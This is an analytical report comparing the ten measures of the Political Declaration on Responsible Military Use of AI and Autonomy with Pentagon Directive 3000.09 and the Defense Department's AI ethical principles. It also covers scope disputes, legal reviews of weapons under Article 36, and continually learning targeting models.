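# The ten measures of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, and their roots in Pentagon policy

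## The declaration, the directive and the ethical principles

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a two-page, non-binding international text, led by the US, on how armed forces should develop, deploy and use artificial intelligence (AI). States join by publicly endorsing it, which does not change their obligations under international law. Its core is ten measures, lettered A to J. Most of their wording comes from two earlier internal policies of the US Defense Department (the Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025): a directive on autonomy in weapon systems and five ethical principles for AI.

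The United States unveiled a first version of the declaration, with twelve sets of practices, on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at a summit on military AI organized by the Netherlands and South Korea. It had not announced any endorsing states by the end of October, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note for the American Society of International Law. The present text, with ten measures, came out in November. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 endorsements on 1 November 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) dates the declaration itself to 9 November and counts 58 endorsing states as of 27 November 2024.

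The declaration's non-binding form reflects the US position in an older argument. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN forum that works by consensus. A clear majority of states there want a binding treaty, but the United States opposes one and prefers statements on how existing law applies. Campaigners for a treaty therefore disliked the declaration from the start. An official of Stop Killer Robots, quoted in the American Society of International Law note, called the February 2023 version "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years".

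### What the text contains

The declaration's preamble sets out general duties. Military use of AI must comply with international law and be accountable, which in military operations includes use within a responsible human chain of command and control. States should weigh risks against benefits, minimize unintended bias and accidents, and apply the measures at the relevant stages of a system's life, from design to retirement.

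The ten measures come next, and the verb in each is "should". In plain terms:

- A: States should make sure that their armed forces adopt these principles and put them into practice.
- B: States should take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI lawful, and should consider how AI could help them protect civilians.
- C: Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, weapons included.
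- D: States should take active steps to minimize unintended bias.
- E: The personnel concerned should exercise appropriate care when they develop, deploy and use military AI.
- F: Developers should work with methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that the state's own defense personnel can examine and audit.
- G: People who use a system, or approve its use, should have enough training to judge when to rely on it and to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.
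- H: Each system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and engineers should build it for those uses.
- I: States should test systems rigorously within those uses and throughout their lives, and should check that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features.
- J: States should put safeguards against failure in place, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

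The verb changes to "will" in the six commitments that follow. Endorsing states will implement the measures, publicize their commitment and release "appropriate information" about implementation, support other efforts toward responsible and lawful use, continue discussions among themselves, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to the rest of the world. A closing paragraph explains what "artificial intelligence" and "autonomy" mean.

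### AI, autonomy and the law of war

The declaration's closing paragraph acknowledges that AI and autonomy are open to "a range of interpretations". For its own purposes, the declaration defines AI as machines' ability to do work that would normally take human intelligence. Its examples include making predictions, learning from experience and recognizing patterns. The wording is nearly the same as in the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy. The strategy's list of example tasks ended with "taking action", as did the list in the February 2023 version of the declaration. The list in the November version ends with "generating recommendations" instead, although the next sentence still covers AI that guides a physical system.

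The Defense Innovation Board, a federal advisory committee to the Secretary of Defense, criticized this definition in its *AI Principles* of October 2019. The Board objected that the definition made human intelligence the benchmark for machines, when birds and insects can also perform many of the listed tasks. It preferred to treat AI as a variety of information-processing techniques for goal-oriented tasks. The declaration nevertheless uses this definition, alongside principles that the Board proposed.

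The declaration covers any "military AI capability", which means any AI that armed forces use, from weapons to decision support to payroll. It treats autonomy as a separate idea, a spectrum that involves "a system operating without further human intervention after activation". A weapon can be autonomous without AI. The Defense Innovation Board gave the example of Pave Tiger and Seek Spinner, two American anti-radar drones of the 1980s that never reached full deployment. Both would count as autonomous weapons under Pentagon policy, though neither depended on AI. Conversely, a program that helps a personnel office choose candidates for promotion may use a lot of AI and have nothing to do with weapons.

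The law of war is the treaty and customary law that governs conduct in armed conflict. The declaration calls it international humanitarian law, and many military lawyers prefer "law of armed conflict", but the three names mean the same thing. Its basic rules include distinction (attacks may target only military objectives, never civilians as such) and proportionality (an attack is prohibited if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage). These duties fall on people, and the Defense Innovation Board stressed that a commander must still judge proportionality when the weapon is autonomous or uses AI.

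### The directive

Directive 3000.09 is an internal Pentagon policy that applies to every part of the department, including the military services, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on 21 November 2012. Its replacement, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023, three weeks before the declaration's launch in The Hague.

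The Department of Defense's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, gives a requirement to renew directives within certain periods as one reason for the 2023 reissue. Garamone (2023) wrote in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, a Pentagon news story published the same day, that the core of the policy "remains unchanged". In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a further update within 90 days.

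The central rule in both versions is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The stated aim is to reduce the likelihood and harm of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. Most of the rest of the directive supports that aim through testing, training, legal review and, for certain autonomous weapons, a senior review in which three top officials must approve the system before formal development and three must approve it before fielding. The Congressional Research Service notes that, contrary to some news reports, US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

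How far these rules apply to a weapon depends on its category, which depends on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The Israeli Harpy, a drone that could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, arguably meets that description, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is a ship's defensive system that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches and can halt it.

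A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In a fire-and-forget missile, for example, software steers the missile after launch, but a person has already chosen the target.

The word "intended" matters because the same hardware can count as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril, an American defense company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out an entire mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to engage or abort. On that account, the Altius could be autonomous but operates as a semi-autonomous weapon, according to Just Security.

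The definition of a target group is also unclear in some cases. Under the 2023 directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. Just Security describes a case between the two. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the swarm arrives. The operator selected a formation that no longer exists, and the definition does not settle whether that selection still allows the drones to hunt down the tanks one by one.

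The 2012 directive addressed how weapons behaved, whatever technology produced that behavior, and did not deal with AI as such. The 2023 directive added AI, chiefly through paragraph 1.2.f, which requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's five ethical principles and reproduces them all.

### The ethical principles

The Pentagon assigned the first draft of those principles to the Defense Innovation Board. By its own account, the Board spent twelve months on the work and held two public listening sessions, three sessions with AI specialists, two practical exercises with defense leaders and staff, and 13 meetings of an informal working group that included representatives of partner countries. The Pentagon's news report, *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, gives the duration as 15 months. The Board published its proposal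 in October 2019, and the Secretary of Defense adopted the principles, with changes, in a memorandum of 21 February 2020.

Each adopted principle has a one-word name. Under "responsible", personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. Under "equitable", the Pentagon promises "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias". "Traceable" requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and that its methods, data sources and design records be "transparent and auditable". A "reliable" system has "explicit, well-defined uses", and for as long as it is in service, the Pentagon checks its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses through testing and assurance, meaning the trials, analysis and monitoring that give grounds for confidence in a system.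 Under "governable", engineers design the system to fulfill its intended functions and to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and someone must be able to "disengage or deactivate" it if it shows unintended behavior.

The Pentagon changed some of the Board's wording when it adopted the principles. For instance, the Board's version of the responsible principle mentioned judgment but not care. The Pentagon added "care," which the 2012 directive had long required of people who operate weapons. It also changed the Board's "should" to "will" in describing what the Pentagon would do. The declaration's measures, which refer to states in general, again use "should."

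The principles have always covered more than weapons, unlike the directive. When the Pentagon adopted them, Dana Deasy, then its chief information officer, said they applied in both combat and noncombat situations.

### From Pentagon policy to the ten measures

The 2023 directive reproduces the ethical principles, so it contains the closest Pentagon precedent for every measure that has one. The table gives the relevant paragraph of the directive and the year the Pentagon first adopted each rule or principle.

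| Measure | Subject | Nearest ancestor in the 2023 directive | First adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adoption by the armed forces | None of its own | – |
| B | Lawful use | Legal reviews, 2.9.c | 2012 |
| C | Senior oversight | Senior review, 1.2.c and Section 4 | 2012 |
| D | Unintended bias | Equitable principle, 1.2.f.(2) | 2020 |
| E | Appropriate care | "Appropriate care", 1.2.b; responsible principle, 1.2.f.(1) | 2012; 2020 |
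| F | Transparent, auditable development | Traceable principle, 1.2.f.(3); see also 1.2.a.(2)(c) | 2020; 2023 |
| G | Training | Training duties, 2.9.b.(7) and (8) | 2012 |
| H | Well-defined uses | Reliable and governable principles, 1.2.f.(4) and (5) | 2020 |
| I | Testing and assurance | Reliable principle, 1.2.f.(4); retesting rule, Section 3.c | 2020; 2012 |
| J | Safeguards against failure | Governable principle, 1.2.f.(5) | 2020 |

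Measure A is the exception because the Pentagon can issue a policy directly to its own staff, whereas a foreign ministry that endorses an international text still has to get the armed forces to act on it. In *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary that appeared days after the November text, Steene and Jenks (2023) explain that endorsement is a political act and that Measure A adds the practical work that has to follow inside the military.

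For the other nine measures, the main evidence that they descend from Pentagon policy is shared wording. The 2012 directive required new tests after any change to a weapon, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Measure I applies the same phrase to AI that keeps learning. Measure F lists methodologies, data sources, design procedures and documentation, the same four items in the same order as the traceable principle. Two groups of drafters are much less likely to produce that list independently than a common phrase such as "appropriate care".

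Sasha Baker, then the acting head of Pentagon policy, said that the declaration "builds on" the department's ethical principles and its policies on autonomy in weapons, Vergun reports in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

The Steene and Jenks commentary goes further by discussing the measures one at a time. Shawn Steene helped develop the declaration as a senior adviser on autonomous weapons in the Pentagon's policy office, which also produced the directive. Chris Jenks, a law professor and the senior law of war adviser to the US Army's top lawyer, had no part in developing the declaration. Their commentary is good evidence of what the American drafters had in mind, but weaker evidence of how other endorsing states read the text, since it binds none of them and Steene and Jenks wrote it partly to promote the declaration.

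In their commentary, Steene and Jenks explicitly state the origin of only one measure, writing that measure D "is based on" the equitable principle. They are more guarded about measure C, citing the directive's senior reviews as examples of the oversight that the measure calls for. This shows that the Pentagon's procedure would satisfy measure C, but not that the measure came from it. For most of the remaining rows of the table, the case for a Pentagon origin rests on the wording alone.

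Some of that wording may also have come through NATO, whose principles for military AI, adopted in October 2021, closely resemble the Pentagon's. The Pentagon's equitable principle has "deliberate steps" against bias, while NATO's text and measure D both have "proactive steps".

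## Which systems the measures cover

The ten measures apply to the development, deployment or use of "military AI capabilities". The declaration defines AI but not "military AI capabilities", so its scope depends on the definition of AI and on the word "military". That scope includes more than weapons. Measure C covers high-consequence applications "including, but not limited to," weapon systems, and the definition of AI extends to tasks that remain "purely in the digital realm".

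Steene and Jenks are more explicit, writing that the phrase "is not a euphemism for AI-enabled weapons". Their list of what else it includes covers intelligence fusion, accounting, the recruitment and promotion of personnel, and decision support. Decision support software helps people decide, for instance by ranking options or recommending targets, but does not carry out the decision. Other endorsing states did not sign their list, but a state that wanted to confine the measures to weapons would still struggle to find support in the Declaration's text.

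Although the declaration's title names autonomy alongside AI, its measures cover autonomy only where AI produces it. They apply to AI capabilities, "including those enabling autonomous functions and systems". A weapon that finds its own targets by simple fixed rules could therefore fall outside the declaration.

### The directive's narrower scope

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive starts from weapons instead. It governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design through to use in combat, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. The force can be lethal or non-lethal, kinetic or non-kinetic, so a jammer that picks its own targets could count. The directive then excludes seven things:

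- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew on board
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

Other rules still apply to systems that the directive excludes. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 update, told reporters that "a number of different policies" already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023).

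The last exclusion matters most for a comparison with the declaration, because it leaves out logistics and personnel software and most decision support. Its exact scope depends on the definition of "weapon system", for which the directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms.

The directive and the declaration therefore overlap only on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI. For example, only the directive covers a homing missile with conventional software, while a payroll program that uses AI falls under the declaration alone. A Pentagon official quoted by Garamone in January 2023 said that "not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI-enabled capabilities".

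### Weapons rules for every kind of AI

The declaration's broad scope comes from the ethical principles, which apply to the Pentagon's "AI capabilities" in general and never mention weapons. Many of its procedures come from the directive: legal reviews, senior oversight, operator training and checks on safety features after a system changes. The drafters had to loosen those rules so that they could apply to every system the declaration covers.

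The 2023 directive, for example, describes failure in terms of unintended engagements, which must become rare and limited enough to be acceptable while the weapon can still carry out its mission. Measure J applies to "any and all military AI capabilities", as Steene and Jenks confirm. These include systems that don't engage targets, such as accounting programs, so the measure refers to "failures" without defining them.

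The declaration also omits the directive's requirement that a weapon complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended, or else stop or obtain further operator input. Testing under the directive must show that a weapon works "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", while under measure I, testing should be "appropriate and rigorous".

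"Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures (B, C, E, G, I and J). According to Steene and Jenks, the word allows effort to vary with the stakes, so testing should be more rigorous and safeguards more stringent when a failure would be more consequential.

Some of the rules written for weapons also suit other systems. Training against automation bias is at least as useful to an analyst who reads machine-generated target lists all day as to a missile operator. Other rules are awkward to apply outside weapons. The "critical safety features" of a promotion-screening model would be hard to identify, and payroll software would raise few questions for a law-of-war review. Measure B avoids the second problem by giving legal reviews only as an example of an appropriate step.

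### Five test cases

Each system in the table is assumed to belong to the US armed forces, because the directive and the ethical principles are Pentagon policies. For another endorsing state's systems, only the last column applies.

| System | 2023 directive | Ethical principles | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI target-recommendation tool | Only as part of a weapon system | Yes | Yes |
| AI promotion-screening model | No | Yes | Yes |
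| AI cyber tool | No | Yes | Yes |
| General-purpose chatbot for staff officers | No, unless it becomes part of a weapon system | Yes | Yes |
| Older rule-based missile-defense gun | Yes | Only if it counts as AI | Only if it counts as AI |

Whether the directive covers a target-recommendation tool depends on whether the tool is part of a weapon system. The directive's glossary counts a weapon system as semi-autonomous if it cues potential targets to an operator or ranks targets already selected, as long as the operator controls selection. Software in a headquarters that sends suggested targets to planners, who then choose an aircraft or missile battery, seems more like a non-weapon system. The directive does not explain how closely such software must be connected to a weapon before it becomes part of one. The declaration covers the tool in either case.

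A promotion-screening model is not a weapon, so the directive does not apply to it, but the ethical principles and the declaration do. Steene and Jenks use such a tool as an example in their commentary.

An AI program that chose enemy servers and attacked them without human approval would be an autonomous weapon in the ordinary sense. The directive excludes such programs, but the declaration covers them. Neither document would cover a cyber weapon that follows a fixed script and uses no AI, although the law of war would still apply to its use in armed conflict.

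A general-purpose chatbot that summarizes reports for staff officers is plainly outside the directive, but the same model can also be used for very different tasks. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, describes systems such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT as able to analyze large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets. The declaration applies to all of these uses, but the care and testing that count as "appropriate" depend on the task, and this range makes measure H's call for well-defined uses harder to meet.

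The directive applies to a 1980s ship's gun that tracks incoming missiles by radar and fires according to fixed rules, because the gun can select and engage targets without further intervention. Such guns usually qualify for an exemption from senior review, however. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of armed conflict, points out that the usual definition of autonomous weapons includes "mundane platforms" that have existed for decades.

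The gun probably "selects" targets, though one could argue that it merely detects whatever matches its rules. Heather Roff, a researcher quoted by the Future of Life Institute, complained that the Pentagon's definition left this unclear: "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" The 2023 directive defines target selection as identifying a target or specific group of targets "for engagement", and the gun's whole purpose is to identify missiles to shoot at.

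It is harder to say whether the gun is AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published Gregory Allen's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* in 2022. Allen, then at CSIS, noted that people routinely called IBM's chess computer Deep Blue "AI" in 1997, but its stronger successors are just "software". When the US military calls a system AI-enabled, it almost always means that the system uses machine learning, in which software derives its behavior from training data. Russian manufacturers use the label for automated systems that involve no machine learning.

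Allen asked the Pentagon to define "AI-enabled" in its update of the directive, but the glossary of the 2023 version does not define AI. The declaration does define it, without mentioning machine learning, and gives "recognizing patterns" as an example. A gun that distinguishes a missile from a seagull arguably does that. Two endorsing states with the same gun could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the ten measures apply to it, without either misreading the text.

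The same uncertainty affects more aggressive weapons. Allen gives the example of the Harpy, an anti-radar drone that can circle for up to nine hours while conventional software compares radar signals with a stored library. A government that equated AI with machine learning could therefore apply the declaration to a payroll system that uses machine learning but not to the Harpy.

### Is the broad scope an advantage?

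Software that isn't a weapon can still determine who gets attacked. For example, a program might wrongly list a school as a military site, and an officer might then approve a strike on it with an ordinary bomb. The directive's safeguards would apply at most to the bomb, not to the program that listed the school.

On the public record, the most advanced AI models have influenced American targeting through decision support, which the directive largely leaves out. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 US campaign against Iran, according to NOTUS. Early in that war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike drew scrutiny to the use of AI in targeting, though the NOTUS report does not establish that AI caused the error. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic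 Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon "is not publicly known" to use any frontier AI model within autonomous weapon systems.

Allen observed that by 2022, eight years of UN talks had produced no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Governments could endorse the declaration without one, because its measures apply to AI in weapons whether or not those weapons count as autonomous.

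The main drawback of this breadth is a loss of detail, because a standard that must fit payroll software can include little that is specific to missiles. The directive requires weapons designers to include anti-tamper mechanisms, clear feedback on the system's status and procedures for switching functions on and off. The declaration has no such list to guide a government without its own policy. Its principle that safeguards should grow with the stakes sets no minimum, and that same government judges both how bad a failure would be and how much protection is enough.

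These arguments are compatible, since a text can cover all military AI and still set stricter rules for weapons. The Pentagon does this in its own policy, through its principles and its directive. The declaration combines parts of both in a single set of measures, and only measure C gives special treatment to high-consequence applications.

### The 2026 dispute over the directive's categories

The White House's June 2026 memorandum orders an update of the directive within 90 days and requires a review every year to account for "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The deadline for the update fell in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

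Human Rights Watch (2023) had already criticized the directive's previous update for leaving key terms ambiguous and for making "problematic amendments" to definitions. The argument in 2026 was over the more basic question of whether categories designed for individual weapons still work when software coordinates hundreds of them.

In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that software that assigns targets and decides when to strike can meet the Pentagon directive's test, which is whether a system can select and engage targets, just as a drone can. People nevertheless apply the definition to the drone rather than to the software. Bondar and Mande would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is built into a munition or runs as the software that commands one.

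The evidence comes mainly from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. A first-person-view drone strike typically requires three to six people, so large numbers of drones need software to coordinate them. Ukraine's Delta system combines data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports. The closest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a program of record in March 2026.

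The proposal leaves unclear whether the directive would cover most of today's decision support. Under the proposed definition, a program that only recommends targets would still not be an autonomous weapon, because a person selects them. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which could include the recommendation program and perhaps much intelligence software.

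Noah Tan made the opposing case in Just Security in July 2026, arguing that the Pentagon should keep its categories and clarify how they apply. But Tan concedes that it is unclear where "agentic warfare" would fall in the directive. Scale AI, an American AI company, uses the term for the approach it promotes, in which AI systems plan, test and execute actions in several steps. Tan also expects that individual weapons may become parts of a larger network, which would make any policy centered on the weapon system harder to apply. The two sides mostly disagree about whether these problems call for a new definition or better guidance on the old one.

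Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that the 2023 version was written to be adaptable to new technologies. Its definition of an autonomous weapon names no particular technology, which gives his claim some support. NOTUS wrote that the directive "does not cover the use and specific testing protocols" for AI. That is too sweeping, because the 2023 version requires tests to show that AI in a weapon is robust and that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data. The directive has no comparable rule for AI outside weapons.

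Some members of Congress want to close that gap. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the defense secretary in a letter of 12 June how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire. His question covered autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems".

The Senate Armed Services Committee took a similar approach in its draft of the annual defense bill, with a single framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. The draft would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. That would extend the directive's central rule to planning software without reclassifying it as a weapon. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the House committee's version is less detailed and would leave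 more to the Pentagon, and that the Senate framework's passage through the full Congress is uncertain.

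## Legal reviews and the law of war

Measure B asks for "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep a state's use of military AI lawful, so a state that never conducts a review can still claim to follow the measure. Steene and Jenks read it this way, listing law-of-war training and mechanisms for reporting violations as other appropriate steps. They cite Directive 2311.01, the Pentagon's law-of-war policy, as one place where the US military sets out such steps. These steps don't fully replace a review, because a review can keep an unlawful weapon out of service, while a violation is reported only after someone has used the weapon.

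The measure also refers to states' "respective" obligations, which vary with the treaties each state has joined. A state that has renounced cluster munitions by treaty would have to reject an AI-guided cluster bomb that a state outside the treaty might approve.

### What a legal review examines

Reviewers usually work through three questions, starting with whether any rule prohibits the weapon outright. Treaties ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers, among others, and customary law forbids weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering. A chemical shell is illegal regardless of the software that aims it, and no treaty specifically bans AI in weapons, so at this stage the munition usually matters more than the software.

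Next, reviewers ask whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon fails this test if, in normal use, forces cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The classic example is a long-range rocket so inaccurate that it could land anywhere in a city. When software selects the targets, reviewers need evidence that it can distinguish military objectives from civilian objects, even if the weapon can be steered precisely.

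Few weapons fail either test, so the outcome depends largely on the last question, whether forces can use the weapon lawfully in the circumstances they expect. A drone that attacks anything with the heat signature of a tank might be lawful in an empty desert but not on a road full of tractors. Reviewers can approve such a weapon with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, suggests three for AI systems whose behavior experts cannot adequately explain or predict: defensive use only, use only in stable and predictable environments, or direct human control at all times. If no condition is adequate, reviewers may have to keep the system off the battlefield.

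AI makes the evidence in a legal review harder to judge. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network behaves as it does, and its training data may be incomplete or biased. An adversary can also deceive the network, such as by altering a school bus so that the software takes it for a military transport. Buchan warns that even a system with an excellent test record at distinguishing combatants from civilians may owe its results to "more luck than judgement" if nobody can explain them.

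Good test results justify less confidence outside the test conditions for an image classifier than for a bomb. Militaries have long accepted statistical evidence about weapons, such as how far a bomb typically lands from its aim point, and engineers understand the physics of a falling bomb well enough to predict how it will behave in different weather. They have no comparable theory of how an image classifier will behave in a city that was not in its training or test data.

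### A treaty duty for most states, a policy for the United States

Most countries have a treaty duty to review new weapons. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions with more than 170 parties. Each party must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies in peacetime, begins when a state studies or develops a weapon, and also covers weapons the state buys. Reviewers must consider every rule of international law that binds the state, not just the law of war.

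Article 36 leaves the review procedure to each state. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2017) noted that the article offers no concrete guidance on how to formalize a review. Some states have standing committees, but a single official can also conduct one. Buchan thinks even a battlefield commander could, though perhaps not for complex AI, since a commander may lack access to the necessary technical experts.

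Few states are known to conduct reviews. In 2017, SIPRI described the number with a formal mechanism as "very limited". The best count in recent scholarship, which Buchan cites, is fewer than 20 countries. That figure comes from a 2019 article and may be out of date, and governments tend to keep their reviews secret, so the true number could be higher. Even if all the countries counted had endorsed the declaration, at least 39 of the 58 endorsing states would have had no publicly known review process. Any of those states that are parties to the protocol already have a duty to conduct reviews, and the words "such as" in measure B do not relax it.

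The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I. According to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), it has conducted legal reviews of weapons as a matter of policy since 1974, three years before the protocol. Directive 5000.01, which governs how the Pentagon acquires weapons, requires these reviews today. The United States has also told other governments that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind states outside the protocol too.

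Buchan finds it difficult to say whether Article 36 is customary law. The protocol's wide membership supports the claim, as does an earlier review obligation in the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868. But many parties probably do not comply, and the only two non-parties known to conduct reviews, the United States and Israel, do not accept that Article 36 binds them. Buchan instead derives a narrower duty from the Geneva Conventions, whose parties must "respect and ensure respect" for the law of war. In his view, a state cannot do that without reviewing a weapon before fielding it. This duty would bind the United States, which is a party to the Conventions, but it would not require a review during development.

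Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of certain autonomous weapons. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, the officials who conduct the senior review must verify that a preliminary legal review is complete before formal development, and that a further legal review is complete before fielding. Both legal reviews are done in coordination with the Pentagon's general counsel. The first can identify a problem while the design is still relatively cheap to change, and the second can draw on test results and the final plans for using the weapon.

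The Department of Defense's 2012 directive had the same two stages of legal review, and it expressly excluded these reviews from its waiver for urgent military need. The 2023 version omits that exclusion but is more explicit about changes to existing weapons, requiring legal reviews of any intended "modification". This requirement also covers weapons exempt from senior review, such as semi-autonomous missiles, though the directive does not specify a preliminary and a final stage for them.

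Measure B keeps neither the two stages nor the rule on modifications.

### Targeting software

If a program recommends buildings as targets and a person approves each strike, the need for an Article 36 review depends on whether the program is a "means of warfare". Lawyers typically define this as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability.

Buchan applies that definition to three systems that Israel used in the war with Hamas that began in 2023. Lavender marks suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets, Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes, and Gospel identifies buildings and other structures. People make the final decisions, but Buchan concludes that all three systems are means of warfare because they inform the choice of targets. Software that maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate would not qualify.

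The American rule is narrower, covering only weapons and weapon systems, so American lawyers would have to decide whether the program is part of a weapon system. In a 2017 paper for UN talks, the Netherlands and Switzerland proposed asking whether a component is an "integral element" of the weapon, such as a targeting sensor inside a missile. Buchan counts all of Iron Dome, Israel's air defense system, as one weapon system because it runs in an uninterrupted chain from identifying a rocket to intercepting it. With a program like Lavender, human analysts and officers interrupt that chain. An American equivalent could therefore go into service without a weapons review, even though an ally that accepted Buchan's reading of Article 36 would have to review the same software.

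The CSIS proposal to treat AI targeting software as a weapon system in its own right would close this gap if the Pentagon used the same definition for its legal reviews.

Under measure B, a state can choose a different step for such a program, for example a rule that analysts confirm each target from a second source. That rule may well be useful, but it works only if analysts have time to follow it, and it does not require anyone to find out the program's error rate before deployment. A legal review would at least give lawyers a chance to ask about that rate.

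### Models that change after their review

A review examines a system at one point in time, but a machine-learning model may change soon afterward because engineers retrain it on new data or because it keeps learning in the field. Wood and Hamilton note that militaries have good reason to retrain models on data from the current theater, and that small changes to the data or training process can significantly alter a model's behavior. Testing one version can also take longer than developing the next one.

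Lawyers disagree about when such a model needs another review. Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews extends them across an autonomous weapon's life, including its time in service. Buchan considers this unnecessary and would require a new review only after a "material change". For example, software that defends a state's networks would need one if engineers modified it to pursue attackers into their own networks, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel would not.

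Buchan's threshold is easier to apply to deliberate upgrades than to gradual learning. Learning can make a model slightly more likely to classify a truck as a missile launcher without any engineer deciding that it should, and nobody may notice until the change has affected many decisions. A state that adopts this threshold therefore needs to monitor its models closely enough to know when a change has become material. With that much monitoring, its approach differs fairly little in practice from Australia's.

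The 2023 directive has similar difficulties. It requires a legal review of an intended modification, but learning in the field may not count as an intended modification. Before a weapon that goes through senior review is fielded, the reviewing officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify changes in the environment, data inputs and use. The directive does not specify when the monitoring results should lead to a new legal review. Measure I's checks on safety features may not help either, since a model can keep all its safety features and still become worse at recognizing civilians.

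Wood and Hamilton propose making review continuous throughout development. Militaries would place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies, which could consult them whenever they wished. Wood and Hamilton intend the proposal to help with legal reviews, senior reviews and testing, which use much of the same evidence, but they mainly discuss the senior review.

Early advice should prevent some expensive mistakes, since a defect found at the end can force engineers to rework every version built on it. But companies choose when to ask for advice, and a firm under pressure to deliver may avoid the questions most likely to delay its product. An adviser who helped shape a design may also be less ready to reject it, so the final decision would still need lawyers who had no part in the work.

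### A system that moves to another theater

Using a system in a new place can also undermine its legal review. A government might buy a drone for desert warfare, with software trained mostly on images of armored vehicles in open terrain. Two years later, the army might send the same drone to a densely populated region where farmers drive tracked machinery. The reviewers would have considered different circumstances.

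Buchan's test of a material change to the weapon does not clearly settle this case, because nothing about the drone has changed. The United Kingdom's published policy fits the case better because it requires further review after any change in a system's "use or capability". The original review would also help if it limited the drone to terrain where engineers had tested it. To use the drone elsewhere, the army would then have to return to the lawyers or ignore that limit.

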